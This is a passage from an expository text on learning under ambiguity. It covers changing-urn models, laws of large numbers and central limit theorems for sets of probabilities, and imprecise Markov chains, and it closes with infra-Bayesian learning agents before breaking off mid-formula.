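The theorem does not guarantee that θ\* is true. The changing urns can produce a long-run share of 60% in two ways. The coin ball may be black while half of the others are black on average, or it may be white while every urn contains three other black balls. After 60 black draws in 100, the second theory's likelihood is only about three quadrillionths of the best theory's, so the agent discards it for any reasonable α. But the best theory is strange, because it requires the urn to have held three other black balls whenever the draw was black and one whenever it was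 white, although no administrator could have known what the draw would be. If the coin ball is white and every urn does hold three other black balls, the agent becomes certain of the wrong colour. It also rules out a 0.2 probability of black on the next draw, although the next administrator could produce that probability by including only one black ball.

What the agent learns about the coin ball therefore depends on the test, and the economists Daniel Heyen and Xiaoyu Cheng have criticised how the model handles updating. The next draw would be ambiguous even without the test. With α = 0, the agent would keep both explanations of the 60% share, and its predictive interval would run from 0.2 to 0.8. For any value of α, the interval is at least 0.4 wide.

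### A gap that no sample closes

Epstein and Schneider's agent follows the maxmin rule, but the theorem is about the agent's probabilities, so it also holds for a unanimity agent that updates in the same way. Once that agent is certain that the coin ball is black, it has the same preference gaps as with the original ticket, and they are permanent. In Walley's model of a fixed urn, 19 draws were enough for a sweetening of 0.1 to close any gap between the ticket and a sure sum, but no number of draws is enough with the changing urns.

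Learning still changes which pairs the agent can rank. At the start, it prefers a sure 0.75 to the ticket but cannot rank the ticket against a sure 0.35. By the end, it prefers the ticket to 0.35 but can no longer rank the ticket against 0.75.

The size of the lasting gap depends on the likelihoods the agent started with. Epstein and Schneider mention a cautious variant in which the expected number of other black balls lies between 2 − ε and 2 + ε, for some ε from 0 to 1. If the agent learns that the coin ball is black, its predictive interval becomes

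$$\Big[\tfrac{3-\varepsilon}{5},\ \tfrac{3+\varepsilon}{5}\Big]$$

With ε = 1, the interval is again [0.4, 0.8]. With ε = 0.25, it is [0.55, 0.65], and a sweetening of 0.06 closes the gap at 0.6. With ε = 0, no ambiguity remains. Epstein and Schneider regard the choice of ε as subjective, like the choice of a prior, and the description of the urns does not determine it.

### Stock returns

Epstein and Schneider apply the model to an investor who is learning about the stock market. She takes the mean monthly return to be θ + λ, where θ never changes and λ can be anywhere between $-\bar\lambda$ and $\bar\lambda$ each month. She tries to learn θ and treats λ as the effect of many factors that she does not understand. After *t* months with an average return of $\bar r$, her range for the next month's mean return is approximately

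$$\bar r\ \pm\ \Big(\bar\lambda+\frac{\sigma b_\alpha}{\sqrt t}\Big),\qquad b_\alpha=\sqrt{-2\ln\alpha}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of monthly returns. The second term in the brackets is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks towards zero as the data accumulate. The first term never shrinks, so even with unlimited data her range is still $\bar r\pm\bar\lambda$.

For American stocks from 1926 to 2004, σ was about 5.5% a month. Epstein and Schneider choose α = 0.15, which corresponds roughly to a 5% significance test, and in one case they set $\bar\lambda$ to 0.1% a month. With unlimited data, the investor's range for the mean return would then still be 2.4 percentage points a year wide. After the 79 years in the sample, it is about 10.8 points wide, and sampling error accounts for 8.4 of them. Sampling error would take about 960 years to shrink to the size of the permanent part, so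 it would remain the larger source of ambiguity throughout any investor's lifetime.

It does affect her choices, though. Epstein and Schneider's maxmin investor, if she plans only one trading period ahead, buys stocks only if their expected advantage over a safe asset is positive throughout her range. Even with unlimited data, she stays out of the market if she estimates that advantage at less than 1.2% a year. If she does buy, she always invests less in stocks than a Bayesian with the same estimate would, by about a third of her wealth. A unanimity investor whose range included both gains and losses relative to the safe asset could not rank a small purchase of stocks against no purchase.

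### What the agent does not try to learn

The model assumes which features the agent can learn. Epstein and Schneider acknowledge that they fix θ and $L$ at the outset and do not explain where the division comes from. Whether ambiguity lasts depends largely on this assumption. Suppose every administrator happens to put in two black balls and two white ones, and the coin ball is black. An agent that assumed a fixed urn would settle on 0.6 as the probability of black, which would be correct for every later draw. If the agent instead assumed changing urns, it would see the same data, with the share of black draws settling at 60%, but keep its interval of [0.4, 0.8] forever.

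Epstein and Schneider argue that such a long record of stability should not count against the wider interval, partly because a stable share does not show that every draw had the same probability. They point to a large class of processes whose probabilities keep changing, but which no finite sample can distinguish from a process with constant probabilities. They also argue that the Bayesian model with a single likelihood makes a more extreme assumption, that everything about the process is learnable except pure chance. A Bayesian using this model expects to learn the truth, though she may fail if the model is wrong, whereas their agent knows that it may fail.

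This supports letting the agent keep several likelihoods, but it does not show that the evidence requires them. The description of the administrators provides the reason in the changing urns example, but in the stock market example the investor has to supply both the reason and the value of $\bar\lambda$ herself.

### Symmetry of evidence

Epstein and Schneider had a further reservation about their model. The Bayesian theory of learning from repeated draws rests on a theorem that Bruno de Finetti published in 1937, and they had no counterpart for several likelihoods. De Finetti's theorem concerns an agent whose probabilities for an infinite sequence are exchangeable, meaning that they do not depend on the order of the outcomes. Its probabilities must then have the form

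$$P=\int \ell^{\infty}\,d\mu(\ell)$$

where ℓ<sup>∞</sup> makes every draw independent with the same probabilities ℓ, and μ is a prior over ℓ. An agent that merely sees no reason to distinguish one draw from another therefore acts as if all the draws came from one urn of unknown composition.

Epstein and Seo (2010), in *Symmetry of evidence without evidence of symmetry*, argue that this conclusion is too strong. Their example is a coin that different people toss. The agent knows nothing that distinguishes one person's technique from another's, so its evidence is symmetric, but it also has no evidence that the techniques are the same. Epstein and Seo take this distinction from Walley's 1991 book and argue that the single prior, not exchangeability, erases it. Similarly, economists comparing growth across countries may have no further information that separates two countries and still doubt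 that one statistical model fits both.

The distinction shows up in how an agent values bets on two draws. Suppose the agent is certain that the coin ball is black, so each draw from the changing urns has some probability of black between 0.4 and 0.8. A bet that pays 1 if the first ball is black and the second white is worth 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 to a maxmin agent. The reverse bet, on white followed by black, is also worth 0.08. If a fair coin decides which of the two bets counts, the mixture is worth 0.16, because its worst case is a 0.8 probability of black on both draws. Mixing doubles the value because no single pair of probabilities is the worst case for both bets.

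If the agent were sure that both draws came from the same urn, with an unknown share between 0.4 and 0.8, each bet would already be worth 0.16 and mixing would add nothing. Epstein and Seo show that when an agent never gains by mixing a bet with a reordered version of itself, every prior in its set is exchangeable. Such an agent may find the urn's composition ambiguous, but it is certain that every draw comes from the same urn, as in this example.

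Their other theorem allows the gain from mixing. Its axioms require, roughly, that the order of draws not matter, that the poorly understood influences on different draws be unrelated, and that the agent have a stronger form of the usual aversion to ambiguity. The agent then acts as if it had one prior over *sets* of likelihoods. With two colours, each set is an interval of probabilities, so the agent has to learn an interval instead of a number. Every draw has the same interval, but any probability inside it may apply to any draw. The changing urns have this structure, with a black coin ball corresponding to [0.4, 0.8] and a white one to [0.2, 0.6].

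The result supplies much of the missing foundation, but only for maxmin agents. A unanimity agent with the same probabilities would violate the axiom that order does not matter. Black followed by white is worth more than the reverse if the first urn has more black balls, and less if the second does, so the agent has a preference gap where the axiom requires indifference, even though its evidence about the two urns is the same.

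Epstein and Seo (2015), in *Exchangeable capacities, parameters and incomplete theories*, prove a related theorem for an agent who may worry that the draws are connected in some unknown way. When there are two outcomes, they again derive a single prior over intervals. They call the agent's theory incomplete because knowing the parameter still does not give the agent a probability for each outcome. In one of their examples, a policy maker wants to predict whether firms will enter a market. Each market has two potential entrants, and under her theory either both enter or neither does. In a quarter of markets, say, costs are low enough for both outcomes to be equilibria, and the theory does not determine which will occur. Even if she learns this fraction exactly, her probability that both firms enter still ranges from 0 to 0.25.

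### Learning about intervals

To learn which interval is right, an agent needs to know how probable its data are under each interval, but an interval does not give a single probability. Epstein and Seo (2014), in *De Finetti meets Ellsberg*, derive a rule from axioms for an agent with a single prior over intervals. The agent averages the likelihood of the whole sample over the probabilities in each interval, using weights it chooses, and then applies Bayes' rule to its prior. It learns which interval is right but does not try to learn anything within it.

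This rule can give a different answer from the likelihood-ratio test. Suppose 55% of the balls from the changing urns are black in the long run. With α above zero, Epstein and Schneider's agent becomes certain that the coin ball is black. If the agent instead uses Epstein and Seo's rule with equal weights throughout each interval, [0.4, 0.8] and [0.2, 0.6] fit the data equally well in the limit because both contain 55%. The probability of a black coin ball therefore stays at one half, and the predictive interval is [0.3, 0.7] instead of [0.4, 0.8]. Both predictive intervals are 0.4 wide.

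The two approaches also differ over time. In *Symmetry or Dynamic Consistency?*, Epstein and Seo (2011) describe a trade-off between ambiguity, indifference to the order of the draws, and dynamic consistency, which requires an agent to carry out the plans it preferred at the start. Epstein and Seo (2014) explain that, within the maxmin framework, an agent cannot be averse to ambiguity if it is indifferent to order, is dynamically consistent, and ignores possibilities that its data have already ruled out, so its preferences are those of an ordinary Bayesian.

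The rule for updating intervals keeps the indifference to order and weakens dynamic consistency. It suits an agent that sees a sample once and then bets on other draws, such as a policy maker who studies some countries before choosing a policy for another. Epstein and Schneider's model instead keeps dynamic consistency and weakens the indifference to order, because its agent acts repeatedly as the draws arrive and needs its later choices to follow its earlier plans. The theorems about exchangeable intervals therefore support a model closely related to the 2007 model, but not that model itself. The 2011 paper outlines separate axioms for draws ordered in time, which combine learning under ambiguity with dynamic consistency.

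## What do long-run averages reveal when probabilities are known only within bounds?

Under the ordinary law of large numbers, the share of black balls in independent draws converges to the probability of black, provided that this probability is the same for every draw. The changing urns may not meet this condition. If the coin ball is black, the probability of drawing black is between 0.4 and 0.8 and may change from draw to draw. The theorems for such cases replace the single limit with an interval. They do not determine where in the interval the average will be, or whether it will converge.

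### Probabilities that need not add up

A capacity gives every event a number from 0 to 1. The impossible event gets 0, the certain event gets 1, and no event gets a higher number than a broader event that includes it. An ordinary probability is a capacity that must also give the union of mutually exclusive events the sum of their numbers.

The lower probability is a capacity that assigns each event its smallest probability in the agent's set. For a draw from the changing urns, it is 0.4 for black and 0.2 for white, which add up to only 0.6. The upper probability assigns each event its largest probability in the set, which is 0.8 for black and 0.6 for white. An event's upper probability is always one minus the lower probability that it does not occur.

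To average payoffs with a capacity ν, mathematicians use the Choquet integral. For a payoff *X* that is never negative, it is

$$\int X\,d\nu=\int_0^\infty \nu(X>t)\,dt$$

For a ticket that pays 1 on black, the integrand is ν(black) for *t* below 1 and zero afterwards. The ticket's lower and upper means therefore equal the lower and upper probabilities of black, 0.4 and 0.8.

Peng (2010), in *Nonlinear Expectations and Stochastic Calculus under Uncertainty*, starts from expected values instead. A sublinear expectation is the highest expected value over a set of probabilities:

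$$\hat{\mathbb E}[X]=\sup_{P\in\mathcal P}\mathbb E_P[X]$$

If $\hat{\mathbb E}[X]$ is the highest expected value of $X$, the lowest is $-\hat{\mathbb E}[-X]$. The operator $\hat{\mathbb E}$ is called a sublinear expectation because the highest expected value of a sum can be less than the sum of the highest expected values. For example, a ticket on black is worth at most 0.8 and a ticket on white at most 0.6, but the two together are worth exactly 1. Peng prefers expectations to capacities because a capacity generally loses some of the information in the expectation it comes from.

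### Indistinguishable but not identical

In ordinary statistics, "i.i.d." means independent and identically distributed, so the same probability governs every draw. Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *IID*, use the initials for "independently and indistinguishably distributed". Draws are indistinguishable if the agent has the same set of probabilities for each one, though the true probabilities may differ from draw to draw.

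Chen and Epstein (2020), in *A Central Limit Theorem for Sets of Probability Measures*, build on this model. They start with a set of probabilities for a single draw and allow every process in which the next draw's probability belongs to that set, whatever happened before. A smaller set of processes, which they call the product model, contains only those that fix every draw's probability in advance. Only the larger set includes a process in which the probability of black is 0.8 after every black ball and 0.4 after every white one. The product model fits the description of the changing urns better, because the administrators know nothing of earlier draws, but an agent that doubts this description needs the larger set.

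Independence is harder to define for sets of probabilities than for a single probability. In Peng's definition, *Y* is independent from *X* if learning the value of *X* leaves the set of distributions for *Y* unchanged. *Y* can be independent from *X* without *X* being independent from *Y*. One of his examples is a box of 100 balls, with 20 to 25 white balls, the same number of black balls, and the rest yellow. White scores 1, black scores −1 and yellow scores 0.

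Suppose there are two such boxes, and a contract pays the score from the first times the square of the score from the second. If someone fills the second box after seeing the first draw, he can put in 25 balls of each colour after a white ball and 20 of each after a black one. The highest expected payoff is then

$$0.25\times0.5-0.25\times0.4=0.025$$

If the draw from the second box comes first, the expected payoff is zero, because the other score has a mean of zero however its box is filled. The order of the draws therefore matters even though the two boxes have the same set of distributions.

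### An interval in place of a limit

A strong law for capacities comes from Maccheroni and Marinacci (2005), in *A strong law of large numbers for capacities*. Let $S_n$ be the total payoff from the first *n* draws, and let $\underline\mu$ and $\overline\mu$ be the lower and upper means of a single draw. Then

$$\nu\Big(\text{every limit point of } S_n/n \text{ lies in } [\underline\mu,\overline\mu]\Big)=1$$

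A limit point is a value that the average comes arbitrarily close to infinitely often as the draws continue. An average that converges has only one limit point. When ν is the lower probability of a set of probabilities, ν assigns 1 to an event only if the event has probability 1 under every probability in the set.

The payoffs must be bounded, and any two of them must be independent and identically distributed relative to ν. Here independence means that the lower probability of a joint event is the product of the separate lower probabilities. The capacity must be totally monotone, which for two events means

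$$\nu(A\cup B)\ge\nu(A)+\nu(B)-\nu(A\cap B)$$

with a corresponding inequality for any larger number of events. Finally, either the capacity must be continuous, or the payoffs must be continuous or take only finitely many values.

The proof treats each draw as a random *set* of possible outcomes, and the example of the changing urns shows why this works. If the coin ball is black, the agent knows that two of the five balls are black and one is white, but not the colours of the other two. Each draw therefore has a 40% chance of being a ball known to be black, a 20% chance of being the ball known to be white, and a 40% chance of being a ball whose colour the administrator chose. In the long run, at least 40% of draws are black and at least 20% are white, so the share of black lies between 40% and 80%. Nothing in the agent's information restricts the colours of the remaining 40% of draws.

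Total monotonicity and continuity are strong requirements, and the lower probability of a set of probabilities may have neither property. Zhang (2026) drops both requirements in *The law of large numbers for non-additive capacities without continuity*. Zhang instead assumes, roughly, that the upper probability of several draws all being high, or all being low, is at most a constant times the product of their separate upper probabilities. This condition holds whenever the draws are independent under each probability in the set, as they are in the product model.

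Peng's law of large numbers concerns a payoff φ that depends on the average. If each draw is independent from the earlier ones and has the same set of distributions, and extremely large outcomes contribute little, then

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\hat{\mathbb E}\Big[\varphi\Big(\frac{S_n}{n}\Big)\Big]=\max_{\underline\mu\le x\le\overline\mu}\varphi(x)$$

for any continuous φ that doesn't grow too fast. In the limit, the set of possible distributions includes certainty about each value between the two means. This has a practical consequence for an agent that hopes to escape ambiguity by pooling bets. Suppose a contract pays the share of black balls in the next million draws from the changing urns. Pooling removes nearly all the risk that comes from chance in the individual draws, but the contract is still worth anything from 0.4 to 0.8. A unanimity agent cannot rank it against a sure 0.6, just as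 it could not rank a single ticket.

### An average that never settles

In the ordinary law, the two means are equal and the average must converge. When they differ, it need not. Suppose the probability of black is 0.4 for the first 10 draws, 0.8 for the next 90, 0.4 for the next 900, 0.8 for the next 9,000, and so on. At the ends of the second and third blocks, the average probability so far is

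$$\frac{10\times0.4+90\times0.8}{100}=0.76,\qquad \frac{76+900\times0.4}{1{,}000}=0.436$$

Each new block is nine times as long as all the earlier ones together, so it moves the average most of the way to that block's probability. The average reaches 0.764 at the end of the fourth block, then swings between about 0.436 and 0.764 forever. The observed share of black follows this average closely, with a typical error of 0.015 after 1,000 draws and 0.004 after 10,000. If that ratio grew with each block instead of staying at nine, the swings would approach the full range from 0.4 to 0.8.

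Some stationary models rule out such behaviour. *Ergodic Theorems for Lower Probabilities* (2015) shows that a long-run average exists under stationarity and further conditions on the lower probability. These conditions must exclude the changing urns, because the urns allow the block process even though their bounds are the same at every date.

For other processes within the same bounds, the average does not approach both ends of the interval. Peng had proposed using the highest limit point of the average to compute the upper mean, but the mathematician Pedro Terán found a counterexample in which the lower mean is 0 and the upper mean is 1, yet the average converges to 0 on every possible sequence.

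*The Limit Points of the Strong Law of Large Numbers* (Zhang, 2023) shows that, under a regularity condition, at least one probability in the set makes the average certain to keep returning to the upper mean. Others can make it converge to any chosen value between the bounds, or wander forever over any smaller interval. The limit can even depend on early outcomes. With bounds of 0.4 and 0.8, for example, one process gives a long-run average of 0.5 if the first ball is black and 0.7 if it is white. This process belongs to Chen and Epstein's larger set but not to the product model, where the probabilities cannot depend on earlier draws.

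*Strong laws of large numbers for sub-linear expectations* (2010) had already shown that long-run averages have limit points at both ends of the interval. Zhang objects that the continuity assumption behind such results is so strict that it reduces the model to a single ordinary probability. For capacities, how much of the interval the limit points fill depends on how independence is defined. Terán showed that under the product rule in Maccheroni and Marinacci's theorem, they may fill all of it or only part. Zhang's 2026 paper uses a stronger kind of independence and proves that they fill the whole interval with an upper probability of one. This is a weaker guarantee than a lower probability of one, since it concerns what some process in the set would do, and an agent watching one sequence cannot be sure that its own process behaves this way.

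### Central limit theorems and tests

A law of large numbers locates the average, while a central limit theorem describes the fluctuations around it. Peng's central limit theorem covers payoffs whose mean is known to be zero but whose variance may lie anywhere between two bounds. The version in *A hypothesis-testing perspective on the G-normal distribution theory* (2019) also requires a finite third moment and a lower variance bound above zero. The total of *n* payoffs, divided by √*n*, then approaches what Peng calls a G-normal distribution as *n* grows, which represents a set of distributions.

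His box of white, black and yellow balls is an example. The mean score is zero whatever the box contains, but the variance can be anything from 0.4 to 0.5. For a convex function of the total score, such as its distance from zero, the highest expected value comes from a normal distribution with the highest variance, and the lowest from one with the lowest variance. After 10,000 draws, the expected distance from zero is between about 50 and 56. For functions that are neither convex nor concave, finding the bounds requires solving a differential equation, because the extreme case may switch between variances. *Limit theorems with rate of convergence under sublinear expectations* (Fang, Peng and colleagues, 2017) adds rates of convergence, which indicate how good such approximations are in finite samples.

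Chen and Epstein treat the opposite case, in which the variance is known and the mean is ambiguous. Their theorem does not apply directly to the ticket, because the ticket's variance also changes, from 0.24 when the probability of black is 0.4 to 0.16 when it is 0.8. In their example, each trial is worth 1 if it is a success, −1 if it is a failure and 0 if it is neutral. The probabilities of success and failure are either *p* and *q* or *q* and *p*, so the mean changes sign but the variance stays the same. For one-sided questions, such as whether their statistic exceeds some value, the limit is still a normal distribution, with its mean at one end of the interval. The limit is different for two-sided questions, such as whether the statistic falls inside a range. The process most likely to keep it there has a high mean whenever the statistic is below the middle of the range and a low mean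 whenever it is above.

They use this result to test hypotheses about a quantity θ that the agent observes with errors. The errors may have any mean between −κ and κ, and this mean may change from one observation to the next. In large samples, the highest probability that the test statistic falls within *b* of the true θ is

$$\Phi(b+\kappa)-e^{-2\kappa b}\,\Phi(\kappa-b)$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If κ is zero, *b* must be 1.96 for this probability to reach 95%. If κ is 0.5, a *b* of about 1.56 is enough. The range is narrower because the calculation uses the process most favourable to accepting the hypothesis. Chen and Epstein note that the highest probability of rejecting a true hypothesis is therefore typically above 5%. The test also takes κ as known, so it allows for ambiguity of a given size but does not measure it.

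### Can data reveal the bounds?

Long-run averages can show that an interval of probabilities is too narrow, but not that it is too wide. Suppose an agent is sure that the probability of black on every draw lies between 0.55 and 0.65. If the share of black draws settles at 0.7, the agent should abandon this view, because the laws of large numbers rule out that limit for every process the agent considers possible. But a share that settles at 0.6 is consistent with both [0.4, 0.8] and [0, 1], so it cannot show that either interval is too wide.

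Other statistics do not solve this problem. Suppose each administrator privately tosses a fair coin to decide whether the probability of black will be 0.4 or 0.8. The draws are then independent, and each is black with probability

$$\tfrac12\times0.4+\tfrac12\times0.8=0.6$$

Every possible record of draws has the same probability as it would if all the urns were 60% black. So no test can distinguish the two cases, however large the sample, even though the actual probabilities vary across the whole interval.

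A regular pattern is easier to detect. If the probabilities strictly alternate between 0.4 and 0.8, the overall share is again 0.6, but the odd draws average 0.4 and the even draws 0.8. An agent that knows to compare these two subsequences will find the difference quickly. Over *n* draws there are 2ⁿ possible sequences of 0.4s and 0.8s, and the equally weighted average of their likelihoods is exactly the likelihood of a constant 0.6. For any record, some of these sequences will fit much better than the constant, so an agent that searches through all of them after seeing the data will find good fits even if the urns never changed.

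An agent can estimate the bounds by dividing the record into blocks and taking the lowest and highest block averages, but the method's success depends on block length. With 100 blocks of 100 draws from urns that are all 60% black, chance alone will typically produce a lowest average of about 0.48 and a highest of about 0.72, falsely suggesting ambiguity. With blocks of 10,000 draws, the range shrinks to about 0.59 to 0.61. But long blocks also hide real changes. If the probability switches between 0.4 and 0.8 at every draw, all the block averages will be close to 0.6. The method works only if the process stays near each bound for long stretches, and an agent that knows this already has some of the information it was trying to learn from the data.

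*Optimal Unbiased Estimation for Maximal Distribution* (2016) and *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Maximal Distribution under Sublinear Expectation* (2023) study how to estimate the bounds within Peng's framework, where the limit in his law of large numbers is called a maximal distribution. A formula for estimating the bounds still depends on assumptions about how the process moves between them, since the coin-tossing administrators and the constant urns produce the same data.

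An example from Epstein and Seo shows how little a stable share reveals about the source of the ambiguity. There are many urns of 100 balls. A fraction λ of the balls is the same in every urn, and a share θ of these common balls is red. The rest of each urn varies in a way that nobody understands. The probability of red in any urn then lies in the interval

$$[\lambda\theta,\ \lambda\theta+1-\lambda]$$

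Suppose the long-run share of red is 0.6. This is compatible with every value of λ, the fraction of balls that are common, so it doesn't reveal how ambiguous the next draw is. If all the balls are common and 60% of them are red, the probability of drawing red is exactly 0.6. If only 60 of the 100 balls are common and two thirds of those are red, the probability lies in [0.4, 0.8]. If no balls are common, it lies in [0, 1]. The width of the interval is 1 − λ.

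Cheng (2026), in *Improving Robust Decisions with Data*, studies independent draws whose probabilities may differ, and uses the observed frequencies to restrict the average of those probabilities over the sample. In this setting, even knowing every past probability exactly would not determine the future ones, because for any sample size the agent's set can contain processes that assign the same probabilities to every draw in the sample but different probabilities to later draws.

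## What if the environment may change?

Past probabilities can guide an agent only if something connects them to future ones. In a fixed environment, the probabilities stay the same. An environment can also change by a law the agent knows, such as a known chance of switching between two regimes in each period. The agent then has more to learn in every period, but the change creates no ambiguity. If the agent does not know the law, ambiguity can last forever.

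### Change by a known law

Urn A gives a black ball with probability 0.8, and urn B with probability 0.2. Between draws, the urn in use switches with a probability of exactly 0.05. The agent sees the colours but not the urn.

Suppose it begins with even odds and sees a black ball. The probability that this ball came from A is 0.8, but the urn may have switched since, so the probability that the next ball comes from A is

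$$0.95\times0.8+0.05\times0.2=0.77$$

Even a very long run of black balls cannot raise this figure above about 0.93, and a few red balls then lower it again. The agent never stops learning, and its probability of black on the next draw keeps moving between about 0.24 and 0.76.

At every moment, though, the agent has one probability, so it has no belief-based preference gaps. Known switching even removes ambiguity about which urn was in use at the start. In the fixed urn with nine or three black balls, the odds under the two extreme priors always differed by a factor of 25. With switching, the gap between the log odds shrinks by at least 10% after every draw. After 50 draws, the odds differ by a factor of less than 1.02, whatever colours were drawn.

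### A switching rate known only within bounds

Now suppose the agent knows that the current urn is A, but knows only that the switching probability is between 0 and 0.1. This probability may vary from period to period, but in any one period it is the same for both urns. The next ball comes from A with probability at least 0.9, so it is black with probability between 0.74 and 0.80.

For later draws the range is wider. If the switching probability is ε in every period, the draw *n* periods ahead is black with probability

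$$0.5+0.3\,(1-2\varepsilon)^n$$

This falls to about 0.53 after ten periods if ε is 0.1, but stays at 0.80 if ε is zero. A unanimity agent therefore prefers a ticket on the next draw to a sure 0.7, but cannot rank a ticket on the tenth draw against the same sum.

The next table also covers two variations. In one, the switching probability may depend on which urn is in use. In the other, it is never below 0.02.

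| Periods ahead | 0 to 0.1, same for both urns | 0 to 0.1, may depend on the urn | 0.02 to 0.1, same for both urns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 to 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.55 to 0.80 | 0.60 to 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.53 to 0.80 | 0.41 to 0.80 | 0.53 to 0.70 |
| 50 | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.50 to 0.54 |

If the probability of switching may depend on the urn, the worst case for black is a process that leaves A with probability 0.1 and never leaves B. After 50 periods the agent knows little about which urn will be in use. In the last column, ambiguity grows at first. It then shrinks because some switching is certain, and switching eventually makes the two urns almost equally likely, whatever the exact rate.

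In a Markov chain, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. When the agent knows only bounds on these probabilities, the model is an imprecise Markov chain. *Imprecise Markov chains and their limit behaviour* (De Cooman, Hermans and Quaeghebeur, 2008) studies such chains, including one with the structure of the table's middle column. *Average Behaviour in Discrete-Time Imprecise Markov Chains* (2021) points out that these models include processes whose probabilities change over time or depend on the whole past.

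De Cooman and colleagues show that an agent can find its bounds by working backwards from the final period, choosing the worst switching probability at each step. This avoids checking every combination of switching probabilities, the number of which grows exponentially with the horizon. They also prove that, under fairly weak conditions, the agent's set of probabilities for a distant period converges to a limit that does not depend on the starting state. For instance, if the switching probability lies between 0.02 and 0.1 and may depend on the urn, the probability of black ends up between 0.3 and 0.7 whichever urn came first.

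The limit can be wide even if each step has little ambiguity. In one of their examples, a system normally alternates between two states, but at each step there is a small chance ε of a move the agent knows nothing about. In the long run, the probability of either state can be anything from 0 to 1, however small ε is, because the alternation preserves the effects of earlier disturbances. If the system instead normally picks its next state by a fair coin toss, the interval is only ε wide, because each toss erases those effects.

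Ambiguity also grows if the agent can no longer see which urn is in use. Suppose it knows that the current urn is A, then sees a red ball from the next draw but not the urn it came from. If the switching probability is the same for both urns and lies between 0 and 0.1, the ball may have come from A or from the other urn after a switch. The probability of black on the following draw then lies between 0.59 and 0.80, an interval more than three times as wide as before.

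### When the law of change can be learnt

The interval would close if the switching probability were unknown but constant. Suppose the agent sees which urn is in use and counts 50 switches in 1,000 periods. Walley's model, applied to switches instead of colours, puts the probability of another switch between 0.0499 and 0.0519. If the current urn is A, the probability of drawing black ten periods ahead is then between 0.600 and 0.605.

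The agent could learn a constant switching rate even without seeing the urn, as long as it knows what each urn contains. Two successive balls have the same colour 68% of the time if the urn never switches, but only 64.4% of the time if it switches with probability 0.1. The agent can therefore estimate the rate from the share of matching pairs, although it will need many more draws.

An agent can learn about a changing environment as long as the law governing the change stays fixed. If the switching probability can vary, the agent learns only about the past from the same 50 switches. The next switch may still have any probability from 0 to 0.1, so when the urn is A, the intervals are again 0.74 to 0.80 for the next draw and 0.53 to 0.80 for the tenth.

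### Discounting old data

An agent that suspects change may simply give less weight to old observations. Suppose every draw loses 5% of its weight in each period. The weights 1, 0.95, 0.95² and so on add up to 20, so the agent never has more than the equivalent of 20 draws. In the imprecise beta model with *s* = 2, the predictive interval can therefore never become narrower than

$$\frac{2}{20+2}\approx0.09$$

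If the discounted share of black is 60%, the interval runs from 0.545 to 0.636. The agent cannot rank the ticket against a sure 0.6, but could if 0.1 were added to either. With a discount factor of 0.99, the effective sample is 100 draws and the interval is at least about 0.02 wide.

The discounted share never settles, because it depends mainly on recent draws. Even if the urn is always 60% black, the interval covers 0.6 roughly half the time, however long the agent watches. Without discounting, the gap at 0.6 reopened less and less often.

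This ambiguity lasts only because the agent discounts the real draws but keeps the imaginary draws in its priors at full weight. If the imaginary draws aged at the same rate, they would count as only about 0.01 of a draw after 100 periods, and the interval would be less than 0.001 wide. To justify the minimum width, the agent needs a reason to think that change makes it as ignorant as it was at the start. The agent facing a known switching rate also relies mostly on recent draws, but it has no such reason, because it knows exactly how quickly the old ones go out of date.

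### Which assumptions of stability are enough?

Suppose someone replaces an urn just before draw 1,001. The first thousand draws have the same probability as if the urn had stayed in place. Two processes can always agree on all the data so far and differ afterwards. An agent therefore needs an assumption about stability to learn anything about the future, and it cannot get that assumption from the data.

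The strongest assumption is that every draw has the same probabilities, which is enough to close the interval for a fixed urn. The weaker assumption of a constant law of change is enough for the two urns, because the agent can learn the switching rate and use it for prediction.

Ambiguity can last even if the agent assumes a limit on how fast the environment changes. Suppose it assumes only that the probability of black moves by at most 0.001 between draws. It can estimate the next probability by averaging recent draws, but an average of few draws is noisy and an average of many includes outdated ones. The best compromise is about 63 draws, for which the outdated draws can bias the estimate by about 0.03 and the standard error is about 0.06. Including older draws does not improve the estimate, so even after a million draws the agent still has a range of probabilities for the next one.

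A Bayesian can avoid ambiguity by putting a prior over the possible laws of change. She will then always have a single probability for the next draw, but her probabilities for distant draws may depend heavily on a prior that her data cannot check. In the changing urns, the agent has the same information about every draw and believes that the urns are unrelated. Epstein and Schneider argue that a Bayesian model in which draws depend on each other or on the date would not fit this description.

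Partial knowledge can still be useful. In an example from Cheng, a streaming service knows that either every user likes a film with probability one third, or each user likes it with probability 0.6 or 1, which may vary from user to user in any order. Given enough viewers, the service can tell which case holds from the share who like the film. If that share is well above one third, the second case holds, but the service still cannot tell whether the next user's probability is 0.6 or 1.

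### Learning which set is right

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy and her co-authors have developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning in which every hypothesis can leave such questions open. Guarantees for learning agents usually assume that one of the agent's hypotheses describes the environment exactly. Kosoy and her colleagues consider this unrealistic for an AI system that shares the world with people and other systems at least as complex as itself.

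In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) let a hypothesis assign a set of probability distributions to each action. In every round, the environment may use any distribution in the set, and which one it uses may depend on everything that has happened so far. One of their examples is a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe the movement of objects fairly well, but only a set of probabilities can describe the behaviour of people, who may also react to what the robot did earlier.

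Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, explain how such an agent combines two kinds of uncertainty. It can give its hypotheses ordinary probabilities and average over them, but within each hypothesis it considers only the worst case. Suppose it thinks it equally likely that the right interval for black is [0.4, 0.8] or [0.2, 0.6]. It values the ticket at

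$$\tfrac12\times0.4+\tfrac12\times0.2=0.3$$

When an observation rules out some possible futures, an infra-Bayesian agent records what its plan would have earned in them under each probability distribution, whereas ordinary conditioning discards those futures. This record affects which distribution counts as the worst case and keeps the agent's later choices consistent with its original plan.

The agent can learn which set is right, or at least enough about it to choose well, but it does not try to learn which distribution the environment will use next. Sometimes it cannot identify the set. If the probability of black is always 0.5, both intervals in the example contain the true value, so the agent cannot use data to decide between them. Appel and Kosoy allow for this by letting several hypotheses be true at once.

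### A guarantee for the learner

Since the environment can change without warning within its set, the theory judges an agent by what the true set guarantees. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, introduced this standard for repeated choices among actions, which computer scientists call bandit problems. If *V*\* is the highest expected reward that any action guarantees under the true hypothesis, the agent's regret over *T* rounds is

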